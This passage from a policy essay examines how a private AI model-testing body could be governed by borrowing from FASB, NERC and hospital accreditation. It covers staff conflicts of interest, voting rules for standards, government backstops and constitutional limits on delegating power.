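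Having to sell shares could be expensive for the people the body most wants to hire. A researcher who sold $5 million in long-held shares that cost almost nothing would owe about $1.2 million in federal tax. Federal law lets executive-branch officials who must sell holdings for ethics reasons postpone that tax if they reinvest in approved assets, but it doesn't cover the staff of private nonprofits. Congress could give the body's staff the same option in the law that creates the body.

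Broad funds would still be acceptable, even though many of them hold shares in Google, Microsoft and Meta. If an employee has $500,000 in a fund that invests 5% of its assets in one developer, the employee's stake in that developer is $25,000. A report that lowered the developer's share price by 2% would cost the employee $500, which is unlikely to sway anyone.

Medicare's two-year rule on former employers would transfer fairly well to AI testing bodies. For two years after leaving a developer, staff would not test its models, comment on its results or see its files. But if three members of a six-person biology team had recently left the same developer, half the team would have to step aside whenever that developer submitted a model. The testing body would need to spread its hiring across developers or employ extra specialists.

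**Secondments.** A secondment is a loan of staff from one organization to another. Engineers on loan from AI developers would bring a testing body up-to-date knowledge. Hospital accreditors can use working nurses as inspectors because there are thousands of hospitals, and inspectors can avoid those with which they have ties. In frontier AI, every model belongs either to the engineer's own employer or to one of its few direct rivals. Seconded staff should therefore build shared testing tools and stay away from unreleased models and individual results, and the testing body should pay their salaries. These limits would prevent them from helping with urgent evaluations, where the body would probably be shortest of staff.

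**Future jobs.** Medicare's two-year rule covers only past employment, so it would not stop an inspector from taking a job at a hospital they had just inspected. An AI body should require staff to immediately report job talks with a developer and stop working on that developer's models. It could also impose a cooling-off period before former staff may join a developer whose models they recently tested. Six months seems reasonable for most testers, and a year for executives and board members.

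A ban like that needs money or legislation. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. The body could instead keep departing staff on its payroll for a six-month notice period without giving them any sensitive work. If five people earning $1 million each left in a year, this would cost $2.5 million, or about 4% of a $60 million budget. An unpaid ban would be cheaper, but it might deter good engineers from joining.

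People in AI safety often know each other from university, earlier jobs or shared houses, and some are couples. Medicare's list of relatives includes a stepbrother and a grandparent's spouse but not an unmarried partner, a roommate or a close friend. Those omissions would matter a great deal in AI. But if everyone with a friend at a developer had to step aside, the testing body might have nobody left to test that developer's models.

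A workable rule would require staff to step aside from an evaluation if a partner, close relative or member of their household works for the developer, or if, within the past two years, they managed or reported to the person in charge of the model. They would declare close friendships to an ethics officer, who would decide case by case. These declarations are intrusive, and accreditors objected to sending Medicare much less personal declarations. Medicare dropped its plan to collect them every year and will instead see them on request and whenever an accreditor applies for approval. An AI body could likewise keep the details private but publish how many people stepped aside from each evaluation. The ethics officer should come from outside the field, because an insider would probably have friends at the same companies.

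## Writing standards when members get a vote

Firms that must follow a standard usually know things about it that the people writing it don't, so all three bodies ask them for comments before finalizing one. NERC also lets them vote. An example rule from each body shows how much difference the vote makes.

### How FASB changed the accounting for bitcoin

Until recently, an American company that held bitcoin had to mark it down in its accounts when the price fell, but could not mark it back up until it sold. In 2021 FASB asked the public what it should work on, and hundreds of letters mentioned digital assets. The board voted in May 2022 to take up the problem. Anyone can suggest a project, but under FASB's 2011 rules the chair made the final choice and had to report publicly what became of each request.

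Staff research the options, and board members debate them in public meetings. The board then publishes a draft standard, called an exposure draft, and invites comments. In the bitcoin case, it published the draft in March 2023, with comments due in June. The suggested comment period under the 2011 rules is at least 60 days for a major overhaul and at least 25 for a narrower change. FASB can allow less than 15 days only in exceptional cases, after consulting its parent foundation's trustees. Comment letters go into a public file, and the board has to explain in the final standard why it accepted some alternatives and rejected others.

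Companies and auditors can write letters and speak at public forums, but only FASB's seven board members vote. A standard needs a majority of the full board. The published version lists who voted for and against, along with the dissenters' reasons. FASB issued its bitcoin standard in December 2023, 19 months after taking up the project, and companies now record their holdings at the market price.

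Anyone who still disagrees can request a review in writing. FASB then considers whether it dealt properly with the argument the first time and whether anything important has changed since. Companies can therefore reopen a standard with new evidence, but not easily by repeating a complaint the board has already answered.

FASB originally needed five of its seven members to approve a standard. The trustees lowered this to four in 1977, raised it back to five in 1991 under pressure from large companies, and returned to four in 2002 to speed up decisions after the Enron scandal. The five-vote rule let three members block a change, which protected companies from standards that closely divided the experts but also made bad existing rules harder to replace. For an AI body, a four-vote rule with published dissents seems better, because outsiders can at least see how strong the disagreement was.

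Large projects take much longer. FASB began work on a new revenue standard in 2002 and issued two full exposure drafts, the first of which drew nearly 1,000 comment letters. It finished the standard in 2014, and companies then had several more years to prepare.

### How the Joint Commission adds and removes rules

The Joint Commission also takes comments without giving hospitals a vote. Its staff draft requirements with help from expert panels and then hold a field review, in which hospitals and anyone else can comment online, usually for about six weeks. The staff then revise the draft, and the board approves it.

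A rule requiring hospitals to run programs against antibiotic overuse went through field review in late 2015. The Commission approved it in mid-2016, and it took effect in January 2017. Hospitals did not vote on the rule directly, but hospital executives and professional associations hold many of the board seats. The Commission publishes a rationale for new requirements but, unlike FASB, does not publish dissents.

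This process worked better for adding rules than for removing them. The Commission removed 168 requirements at the start of 2023, but by 2025 it still had about 1,550 for hospitals. A revised rulebook with roughly half as many took effect in January 2026, after the Commission merged some requirements and dropped others it considered redundant or outdated. Each requirement probably looked reasonable when the Commission adopted it, but a hospital has to comply with all of them at once, and people who consider one rule at a time can easily miss the total burden.

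The Commission may also have had a less flattering reason for the cut, since a shorter rulebook helps it compete with rival accreditors. Determining which explanation is right would require evidence on whether the deleted rules had been preventing harm, not just a count of them.

An AI testing body could avoid some of this by giving every requirement an expiry date. Staff would then have to justify keeping an old test, and nobody would need to campaign to remove it.

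### How NERC's members help write their own rules

In June 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard requiring grid planners to check whether their systems could cope with extreme heat and cold. NERC's Standards Committee, which the industry elects, chose a drafting team that October. The team's first draft was open for comment from March 20 to May 3, 2024, and won only 18.69% approval, according to NERC's records. The team revised it, a later version passed, and the trustees adopted that version in December 2024. FERC approved it two months later.

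NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming its standards process, describes the normal steps. Anyone can propose a standard. If the Standards Committee accepts the proposal, it invites comments and appoints a drafting team of mostly industry volunteers. The team's first draft is open for comment for at least 45 days. Voters sign up during the first 30 of those days and vote in the last ten.

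If the draft fails, the team usually revises it and holds another ballot, sometimes several times. Once the team has done what it can to resolve the objections, it holds a final ballot, in which earlier votes stand unless voters change them. The team can skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85% approval and the text has not changed since. A standard that passes still needs approval from the trustees and then from FERC.

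A vote makes it hard for the drafting team to ignore the people who run power plants and control rooms. But a big swing between two ballots doesn't show whether the team fixed the draft or weakened it. When NERC revised its own procedures in 2023, the first version got 37.7% approval and the second 97.49%, according to its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025). Between the two ballots, NERC added safeguards to a proposed power for trustees to order standards, including a right for affected parties to ask them to reconsider. The safeguards may well have been sensible, but they also limited the trustees, and the voters included companies that the trustees oversee.

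The voters are divided into ten segments, mainly by what they do on the grid, such as owning power lines, generating electricity or buying large amounts of it. A company can cast one vote in each segment where it qualifies, so a utility that owns lines, runs power plants and serves customers can vote several times.

NERC's list of eligible voters also shrank by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Four of the ten segments have never had enough voters to carry their full weight, and the two segments for electricity customers are chronically short of participants. The white paper mentions voters who oppose a standard because they haven't read it. A ballot like this measures the views of organizations with the staff and patience to take part. Those views may differ from the industry's and are even less likely to match the public's.

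### A standard that fails with 76% of the vote

NERC calculates the share in favor within each segment and gives each segment equal weight, so that the largest segment can't outvote all the others. A segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of that weight for each voter. For a standard to pass, at least 75% of those who signed up to vote must respond, and the weighted share in favor must reach two-thirds.

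Suppose six segments vote as follows, and every opponent gives a reason:

| Segment | Votes cast | In favor | Share in favor | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 108 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B | 30 | 18 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 30 | 18 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| E | 12 | 6 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Total | 216 | 164 | 76% | 5.4 | 3.50 |

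The standard has 76% of the individual votes. But its weighted result is 3.5 divided by 5.4, or 64.8%, so it fails.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) reduces the divisor when a segment is small. The white paper's wording of the voting rule could instead suggest dividing by six, the number of segments voting, which would give 58.3%. NERC also reduced the divisor in a real vote on a physical security standard, reported in its *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*. Weighting can help a standard as well as hurt it, and in that ballot it raised the result from 57.6% (147 of the 255 votes that counted) to 60.75%.

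In the example, the standard needs a weighted score of 3.6 to pass. It would just reach that score if all 12 opponents in segment A switched their votes. Two switched votes in segment E would be more than enough, because one vote in a segment of 12 counts ten times as much as one in a segment of 120. This gives the drafting team a reason to bargain with small segments, even when a large segment has more people who understand the problem.

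Votes against a standard don't count toward the result unless the voter adds comments. If two of the six opponents in segment E voted no without giving a reason, the segment would have ten counted votes, six of them in favor. Its score would rise to 0.60, and the standard would pass with exactly two-thirds. The rule is a good one because it gives drafters specific objections to address, but it also means that a missing comment can change the result of a close ballot.

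### When voters reject a standard the regulator ordered

FERC can order NERC to produce a standard, but voters can reject what NERC writes. Section 321 of NERC's rules covers this situation. The trustees can send the standard back with instructions to hold a public technical conference and a new ballot within 45 days. If approval in the new ballot reaches 60% but not two-thirds, the trustees can consider adopting the standard anyway, after further public steps. The standard in the example, at 64.8%, would fall in that range. The trustees can also have a standard drafted without waiting for voters to agree.

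They went more than a decade without using this power. Then, in 2024, NERC was drafting a standard for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through inverters, devices that convert direct current to alternating current. Some inverters had been shutting down during brief disturbances, when the grid most needed the power. FERC wanted a standard by November, but the drafts kept failing their ballots.

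The trustees used Section 321 that August. After a technical conference in September, a revised standard passed a new ballot in early October, and the trustees adopted it within days. FERC approved it in July 2025. The trustees used Section 321 again within months, for a standard on protecting power plants from cold weather.

In the inverter case, the trustees never had to overrule the voters. The conference may have persuaded some voters, but they also knew the trustees could go ahead without them, and there is no good way to separate the two effects. Either way, a members' vote seems to need a fallback like this when the public is waiting for a safety rule.

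Section 321 applies only when a regulator has ordered a standard. In 2023 NERC therefore added Section 322, which lets trustees order one themselves to deal with an urgent danger. The trustees had not used it by May 2025.

### Trying to make NERC faster

The 2023 changes also allowed shorter comment periods and fewer final ballots, but these saved very little time. NERC's staff estimated that shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all projects combined, and that one project had saved ten days by skipping its final ballot. Half of the high-priority projects still needed special permission to move faster than the new rules allowed.

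One change may have backfired. NERC wanted a quicker comment process for proposals that experts had already examined, but voters would not support making it compulsory. The revised rule instead confirmed that the Standards Committee could choose between the quick and slow processes. Before the change, the committee sent about 19% of the proposals recommended for the quick process through the slow one. Afterwards it sent 83%, which NERC's staff estimated added about 105 working days across the affected projects.

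In February 2025 the trustees set up a task force to find larger changes. Its ideas included hiring outside experts to write standards and using AI to produce first drafts and sort comments. NERC's one-page summary also listed options for replacing the ballot with a small standing group of voters or with notice and comment, which would have made the process much more like FASB's.

The trustees accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. Mitchell (2026) explains in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that NERC would rank proposals twice a year, draw on pools of experts, simplify the ballot and provide a faster route for urgent standards. Proposed changes to the rules were open for comment from May 18 to June 17. Curry writes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that a body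 of around 24 members would replace the large pools of voters. Its main job would be to confirm that the industry agrees, rather than to discover disagreement at the last minute.

APPA and TAPS (2025), which represent smaller and publicly owned utilities, objected to a plan to put nearly all industry voters into three segments. They argued that utilities that depend on other companies' lines have distinct interests and deserve their own voice. LPPC, which represents large public utilities, broadly supported the reforms but opposed making Sections 321 and 322 easier to use.

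These objections matter partly because NERC's eligible voters have to approve changes to the manual that governs the process, as APPA (2025) pointed out. NERC was therefore asking people to vote to reduce their own voting power. An AI testing body that gives developers a vote should expect trouble taking it back, so its charter should at least leave changes in procedure to the board.

NERC can move quickly under pressure even without the reforms. In July 2026 FERC ordered it to write standards for data centers and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*). By mid-October the standards had passed their final ballot. They still needed approval from the trustees and FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). But NERC had been studying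 these sites since 2024, so the work took longer than those three months.

### How long a standard takes

| Body | What members can do | Who decides | Rough time from start to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Comment | A majority of the seven-member board | One to two years for a narrow change; five to 12 for a major one |
| Joint Commission | Comment | The board | About a year |
| NERC | Help draft, comment and vote | Voters, then trustees, then FERC | Often two years or more; about 20 months for the extreme heat and cold standard, which had a deadline |

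These times are approximate because the bodies differ in what they count as the start. The times also leave out the period members get to prepare, which can add months or years.

Difficult subjects and long arguments slow down every process. FASB's revenue standard took longer than most of NERC's, even though companies didn't vote on it, so voting can't be the main reason for delay. A members' vote does add the risk that a draft will fail after the drafting team has spent months on it, forcing the team to start another round.

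### Why AI tests need a different process from AI principles

An AI test can become outdated sooner than any of these bodies could approve it. When Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 the next month, before a committee starting work on a standard based on the first figure would have finished choosing its drafting team.

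In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) notes that AI standards often arrive after companies have put the technology on the market. Relatively few projects at the main international committee on AI standards have dealt with measurement, and there is no shared method for finding out whether a standard has increased trust or innovation. A slow, careful process might therefore produce a test that is out of date without being any better.

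An AI testing body could separate principles from tests. A principle might require developers to find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack before they let anyone outside the company use it. That requirement should still make sense in five years. The test might specify which simulated networks the model attacks, which tools it gets and how many hours it has, and parts of it could be too easy by next spring.

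FASB's process suits the principle. The body would publish a draft, allow at least 60 days for comments, discuss them in public and decide by a majority vote of its independent board, publishing any dissents with the decision. The process could acceptably take about a year, because the principle doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Developers would have plenty of chances to point out mistakes, but they couldn't vote the principle down.

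The test needs a process closer to the Joint Commission's expert panels, but much quicker. A panel of staff and outside specialists could write the test, try it on a few older models and take comments on the method for two weeks. The board would approve it for six months, after which the panel would have to renew or replace it. FASB already uses a specialist panel, the Emerging Issues Task Force, for new accounting problems. The task force's answers take effect only if a majority of FASB members approve, so FASB keeps control without having to work out every detail.

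After a serious incident, even two weeks could be too long to wait, so the body could put a new test into use immediately for 90 days and take comments during that time. Without the short limit, staff would be tempted to call everything urgent.

An AI testing body should keep its live test questions secret, because people will doubt a score if the developer has seen the questions, as they did with FrontierMath. Accounting standards don't have this problem, since a bank can read a draft without spoiling it. The testing body should still publish what the test is meant to measure, how the panel wrote the questions, how it scores answers, and a set of sample questions.

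Developers would reasonably want a way to challenge a test they haven't seen. The testing body could let reviewers with no ties to any developer inspect a random sample of the live questions and publish the error rate. It could also release most of the questions once it retires them. If tests last only six months, a developer that thinks its score was unfair would not wait long for the evidence. Questions that would help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret permanently, so the outside reviewers would be the only check on those.

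Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because one gave it better tools or more time. For example, one team might find that the model completes 20% of a set of simulated attacks, while the other finds 45%. A vote can decide which method becomes official, but not which result is more accurate. The body should report both results, explain the difference and label the official method provisional until other teams can reproduce its results. Publishing dissents would be especially useful here because the minority may prove right within months.

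A NERC-style ballot would also fit AI badly because some developers could vote in more than one segment. Google and Microsoft, for example, also sell computing power and use AI in their own businesses. Suppose six frontier developers formed one segment with a weight of only 0.6, and four other segments each had a full weight of 1, for a total of 4.6. If the developers and every seller of computing power voted no, a standard could get at most 3.0 out of 4.6, or 65%. It would fail even if every researcher, business user and public official in the other three segments supported it.

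Some of NERC's practices are still worth borrowing. The body could hold an advisory vote of all developers on each draft, disregard "no" votes submitted without a reason, and publish the results with a written answer to each objection. If all six developers opposed a test for the same technical reason, the board could still adopt it but would have to explain why in public, at some risk of embarrassment.

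## Giving government the last word

A private body that writes binding rules usually depends on a public authority that could take that power away. A government backstop is the authority's legal power to recognize, fund, overrule or replace the private body. The SEC has such power over FASB, FERC over NERC, and Medicare over the hospital accreditors, but their powers differ a great deal.

### How the SEC stands behind FASB

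FASB's standards bind public companies because the SEC accepts them. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* lets the SEC treat a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain conditions. Most of its trustees must have had no tie to an accounting firm for at least two years. The body must decide by majority vote, take up new problems promptly and be funded by the accounting support fee. The SEC must also judge that the body can make company accounts more accurate and better protect investors.

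In a policy statement the following April, the SEC (2003) found that FASB qualified. Companies have to follow FASB's standards "unless the Commission directs otherwise." The SEC does not vote on each standard, so FASB could issue its bitcoin rule, for example, without waiting for approval. But Congress left the SEC free to set its own accounting standards, so the SEC can override FASB. It could also recognize a second standard-setter. In 2003 the SEC said it had rarely rejected a FASB standard, partly out of respect for the board's independence.

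The SEC also has less visible influence. It expects the Financial Accounting Foundation to tell it whom the foundation plans to appoint as a trustee or FASB member, and to consider the SEC's views before making the final choice. SEC staff can refer a problem to FASB and expect a timely answer. If FASB declines or can't finish soon enough, it is supposed to tell the SEC promptly and help find another solution. The SEC says it doesn't dictate the outcome of projects as long as they protect investors, but it also decides whether they do.

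Congress gave the SEC much more control over the PCAOB. Besides approving the board's rules and budget, the SEC appoints its members and can cancel, reduce or increase the penalties the board imposes on auditors.

### FERC can order a standard but cannot write one

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, no NERC standard takes effect until FERC finds it just, reasonable and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. That exception makes sense, since a large utility might support an expensive requirement precisely because a smaller rival couldn't afford it.

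If FERC rejects any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC and cannot change the wording itself. It can also order NERC to write a standard on "a specific matter," and its regulations, eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*, let it set a deadline.

FERC can approve a NERC standard and order changes to it in the same decision, as it did in June 2024 with the standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold (*Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification*, 2024). The grid had an imperfect rule while NERC worked on a better one, and NERC's trustees later used Section 321 to get the revision finished.

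FERC has more direct control over NERC as an organization. It can propose changes to NERC's bylaws and procedures and put them into effect after public comment. It reviews NERC's performance every five years, and it can fine NERC, suspend it or withdraw its certification. Thomas writes that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order for a standard. Given these powers, that seems slightly too strong, but FERC would find them hard to use. The law allows FERC to certify only one such organization, so decertifying NERC would leave nobody to write new standards until FERC found a replacement.

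FERC can also punish a utility without waiting for NERC. A fine from NERC cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC notifies FERC, which can change the fine or set it aside.

### How the Joint Commission lost its automatic approval

Medicare approves accreditors for up to six years at a time. An accreditor must show that its requirements are at least as strict as Medicare's and that its inspections are comparable to those of state inspectors. The Medicare statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Effect of Accreditation*, gives Medicare 210 days to decide on an application and requires it to seek public comment.

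For more than 40 years the Joint Commission's hospital program did not have to apply for deeming authority, because Congress had granted it in the 1965 Medicare law. By the time Congress changed this, the Commission accredited 88% of U.S. hospitals, according to *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses. GAO had called for stronger oversight in 2004 after finding, as The Hospitalist recounts, that the Commission missed most of the serious problems state inspectors found at a sample of hospitals.

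In July 2008 Congress overrode President George W. Bush's veto of a large Medicare bill. One section of the bill ended the Commission's automatic status after a two-year transition. Under the new wording in the U.S. Code, the health secretary "may recognize" the Commission on terms the secretary sets. The Commission applied in May 2009 and won approval that November for four years starting in July 2010.

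To get CMS's approval, the Joint Commission had to add or revise dozens of requirements to match Medicare's. The changes listed in CMS's *Approval of the Application by the Joint Commission for Continued Deeming Authority* (2009) include requirements to have an infection control officer and to keep a record of which operations each surgeon may perform. Medicare had been accepting accreditation as proof that hospitals met its conditions, even though the Commission's rulebook did not fully contain them. Accredited hospitals may have been meeting these two requirements anyway.

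Later reviews have found smaller gaps. Before its 2022 renewal, the Commission had to tell inspectors to check the lighting on exit routes outside a building. It also had to drop suggested time limits that might have cut inspections short. Medicare then approved it for only three years because the pandemic had prevented officials from watching the Commission inspect a hospital (Federal Register, 2022). CMS approved it again in June 2025 (CMS, 2025).

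Between renewals, an accreditor has to ask Medicare before changing its standards, but it can go ahead if Medicare doesn't reply within 60 days. eCFR's *Ongoing review of accrediting organizations* lets Medicare put a failing accreditor on probation for up to 180 days and then withdraw approval. If patients are in immediate danger, Medicare can withdraw approval at once.

When Medicare withdraws an accreditor's approval, the accreditor's hospitals keep their deemed status for 180 days if they apply to another approved accreditor within 60 days. Ball would instead take legal protection away from the clients of an AI verifier that loses its license, which gives them more reason to avoid a lax verifier. Medicare's grace period makes it easier for the government to close an accreditor, but it would not help much if the Joint Commission failed. If the Joint Commission had 3,000 hospitals at the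 time, rivals and state inspectors would have to inspect nearly 17 a day to finish within 180 days.

An AI law should not copy the secrecy of the Medicare statute, which bars the government from publishing most accreditors' inspection reports on hospitals unless they relate to an enforcement action.

### Five powers compared

| Power | SEC over FASB | FERC over NERC | Medicare over hospital accreditors |
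|---|---|---|---|
| Start a standard | Refers problems and expects a timely answer | Orders a standard on a specific matter, with a deadline | Changes its own conditions, which accreditors then have to match |
| Veto one | Can reject a standard, but does not approve each one in advance | No standard takes effect without approval | Can refuse a change; 60 days of silence counts as approval |
| Edit one | Cannot edit FASB's text, but can override it with its own rule | Cannot edit; can send a standard back, or approve it and order changes | Cannot edit; can withhold approval until the accreditor revises it |
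| Replace the body | Can write standards itself or recognize another body | Can decertify NERC, but cannot write standards itself | Can withdraw approval, leaving hospitals to rivals or state inspectors |
| Defund it | Reviews the annual fee | Can reject or modify the budget | No direct control, but losing approval would cost an accreditor its clients |

The SEC has more power to edit the rules of self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA. Thomas notes that the SEC can add to these rules or delete parts of them.

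### What a backstop adds

A backstop makes standards binding. FERC's approval turns NERC's rules into legal duties without requiring FERC to employ enough engineers to write them all.

Giving government the last word can also make a reluctant industry act. Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organization left alone will do best for itself by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping. If the government can write the next rule itself, the organization's members would rather write it first.

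International accounting shows how strongly a government can press a private standard-setter to reform by withholding recognition of its rules. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the committee was a club for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The SEC could not reorganize a private body in London, but it could decide whether to accept that body's standards in the American market.

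The threat has to be believable, though. The SEC has the legal power to write accounting rules and employs accountants who can draft them. If an AI supervisor had the legal power but no engineers, developers could ignore its deadline and expect it to accept whatever they eventually offered.

### When the overseer has an agenda

The same powers let politicians push a private body toward what its members or an administration wants. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Its chair, Paul Atkins, called on FASB to consider changing its rules to keep "immaterial information" out of interim reports. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026) described this as part of the Trump administration's effort to reverse a long decline in the number of listed companies. The US Chamber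 of Commerce supported less frequent reports, while critics said investors would know less.

It is hard to say whether this was improper pressure. Atkins made the request publicly, and FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said it was fair to ask whether the interim disclosure rules should change. FASB could still refuse. But the SEC reviews FASB's fee and recognizes its standards, so a request from the SEC has more force than the same request from a company.

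Atkins has also put pressure on the foundation behind the international accounting board. In a Paris speech covered in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility*, he objected to the foundation's work on climate reporting and urged it to prioritize stable funding for the accounting board over "specious and speculative issues." An investor who wants climate information might call this interference, but it might seem like good oversight to someone who thinks the foundation had strayed from its job.

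An overseer that appoints the board can move faster. In January 2026, the month it approved the PCAOB's budget cut, the SEC also appointed four new members to that five-person board. It had replaced a majority within weeks, without changing any auditing standard. Ho reports in *Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board ‘Back to Basics’* that Atkins expected the new members to share his approach.

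Congress oversees the SEC and sets its funding each year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a company that loses an argument at FASB can also ask lawmakers to pressure the SEC. Lawmakers can also protect a private body from its overseer, as they did for four decades with the Joint Commission.

### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. Under this limit, called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help an agency regulate, but the agency has to stay in charge. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

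Courts have recently disagreed about how much government control is enough. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the law and could not change the rules itself. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules.

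Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. The New Orleans court accepted the new rule-writing arrangement in 2024 but struck down the enforcement part, because the Authority could investigate and punish people without enough FTC control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings, which left the enforcement question open, and told the courts to reconsider in light of a decision it had made a few days earlier. That decision allowed a private company to help run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, because the company gave advice and a federal agency made the decisions.

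*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) raised a similar problem. FINRA was using a fast-track procedure that could have expelled Alpine, a brokerage, and put it out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. The federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the case. The court let FINRA's hearing continue and did not decide whether FINRA's whole system was constitutional.

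NERC's standards are probably less vulnerable to legal challenge, even though FERC can't edit them, because FERC has to approve every standard and can refuse on broad public-interest grounds. NERC's fines can take effect before FERC finishes a review, but FERC can order a refund, whereas a brokerage that has lost all its customers may never recover.

An AI body that only tested models and published reports would need very little public power, so these cases would pose little danger to it. The risk grows if the body can make binding rules or block a model's release. If it could stop a release immediately and the developer had to wait six months for a government review, a court might see the same problem as in Alpine. It would be safer for the body to recommend a halt and for a government official to decide within, say, ten days. Medicare's rule that silence counts as approval also looks risky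 for binding AI rules, because a developer could argue that no official had made a decision.

*Trump v. Slaughter* changed who controls those officials. For decades, presidents could not freely dismiss the leaders of independent agencies such as the FTC. President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025, and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 2026. According to Gadinis, the decision means that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The SEC and FERC still have the same legal powers over FASB and NERC, but their leaders now have more reason to ask what the president wants before using those powers.

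### CAISI as a supervisor

Thomas would build the supervisor of a private AI body around CAISI, the government's main tester. The supervisor would approve the body's rules or send them back, review its budget, hear appeals and decide which companies count as frontier developers. It could also veto candidates for the body's board and punish developers directly.

CAISI already tests models from the main American developers, which gives it experience the other candidates lack. Thomas points out that the SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator but lacks the technical skills and security clearances to assess cyber or biological threats. A new agency would not inherit another agency's habits but could take years to set up.

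CAISI would still need a new law to do most of this job, because it can't compel developers to cooperate and its parent agency, NIST, does not regulate anyone. Thomas would therefore split CAISI. The staff who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would form the new supervisor, still inside the Commerce Department, while those who work on standards and assess foreign rivals' models would stay at NIST.

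Placing the supervisor in the Commerce Department would not make it neutral, because the department traditionally promotes American industry, as Thomas acknowledges. Thomas argues that after *Slaughter*, any agency will follow the party in power, so moving the supervisor elsewhere would not make it much more independent. But the choice of agency could still affect which staff the supervisor attracts and whose complaints it hears most often.

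Pay may be a bigger problem. Thomas doubts Congress would ever let civil servants earn as much as a private body could pay its engineers. The supervisor might then have to judge tests written by people who know far more than its own staff. At its present size, CAISI could easily end up approving whatever the private body sent it. It would need enough good engineers to repeat some of the body's tests and to write a basic rule itself if the body missed a deadline.

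Before Congress acts, CAISI could approve testing guidelines written by a voluntary industry body. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed them, as Thomas suggests. This would give developers a financial reason to cooperate, but a president could drop the policy at any time, and a developer with enough private customers could give up government sales.

### Does a private board protect testing or escape control?

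*Slaughter* strengthened the case for a private board, because a president who dislikes a test result can now fire an agency's head but not a genuinely private nonprofit's directors. Thomas calls the board the best available protection against policy swinging with each election. Gadinis favors private standards and outside auditors for a similar reason. In September 2026, as he notes, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A tester who works for a president with that view may hesitate to call a model dangerous.

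The case against giving a private board the final say is that its directors wouldn't answer to voters if they wrongly kept a useful medical model off the market, or cleared one that then helped someone attack a hospital. Industry might also have helped choose the directors. The Supreme Court's recent decisions on the president's power to dismiss officials rest largely on the idea that people who exercise executive power should answer to someone the public elects. Moving such decisions to a private board could look like a way around that principle.

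The board may also be less private than it looks. Congress declared that the PCAOB was not a government agency and let the SEC remove its members only for serious misconduct. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB as part of the government and struck down that protection. Congress has also declared that NERC is not part of the government. But in a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, the Court held that such a label does not settle whether a corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes. It looked at whether the government had created the corporation by law for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

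An AI law that let the president or the supervisor choose most of the board would therefore risk undermining the independence it was meant to create. Congress could probably name the first directors, as Thomas suggests, if the board chose their successors. The supervisor's proposed veto over candidates is harder to judge, because a supervisor that used it often enough could shape the board much as it could by appointing directors.

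Even a genuinely private board would not be fully protected. To make its rules binding, it would need approval from a supervisor who answers to the president. The supervisor could reject a rule, cut the board's budget or take months to reply. If Congress removed those powers to protect the board, a court might strike down the whole arrangement for leaving a private body in charge.

A testing body's findings should have more protection than its rules. The body should be able to publish what it learns about a model without anyone's permission, while an official who answers to voters through the president decides whether the developer may release the model. If the official allows the release despite a worrying finding, the public can see that and hold the official responsible.

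Secrecy would make this difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that an AI testing body, unlike FINRA, would produce findings that are themselves national security assets. A supervisor with the power to classify findings could use it to bury them. The law could require the body to disclose publicly that it had reported a serious danger, without giving details, and to send the full report to the congressional intelligence committees, where members of both parties would see it even if the White House objected.

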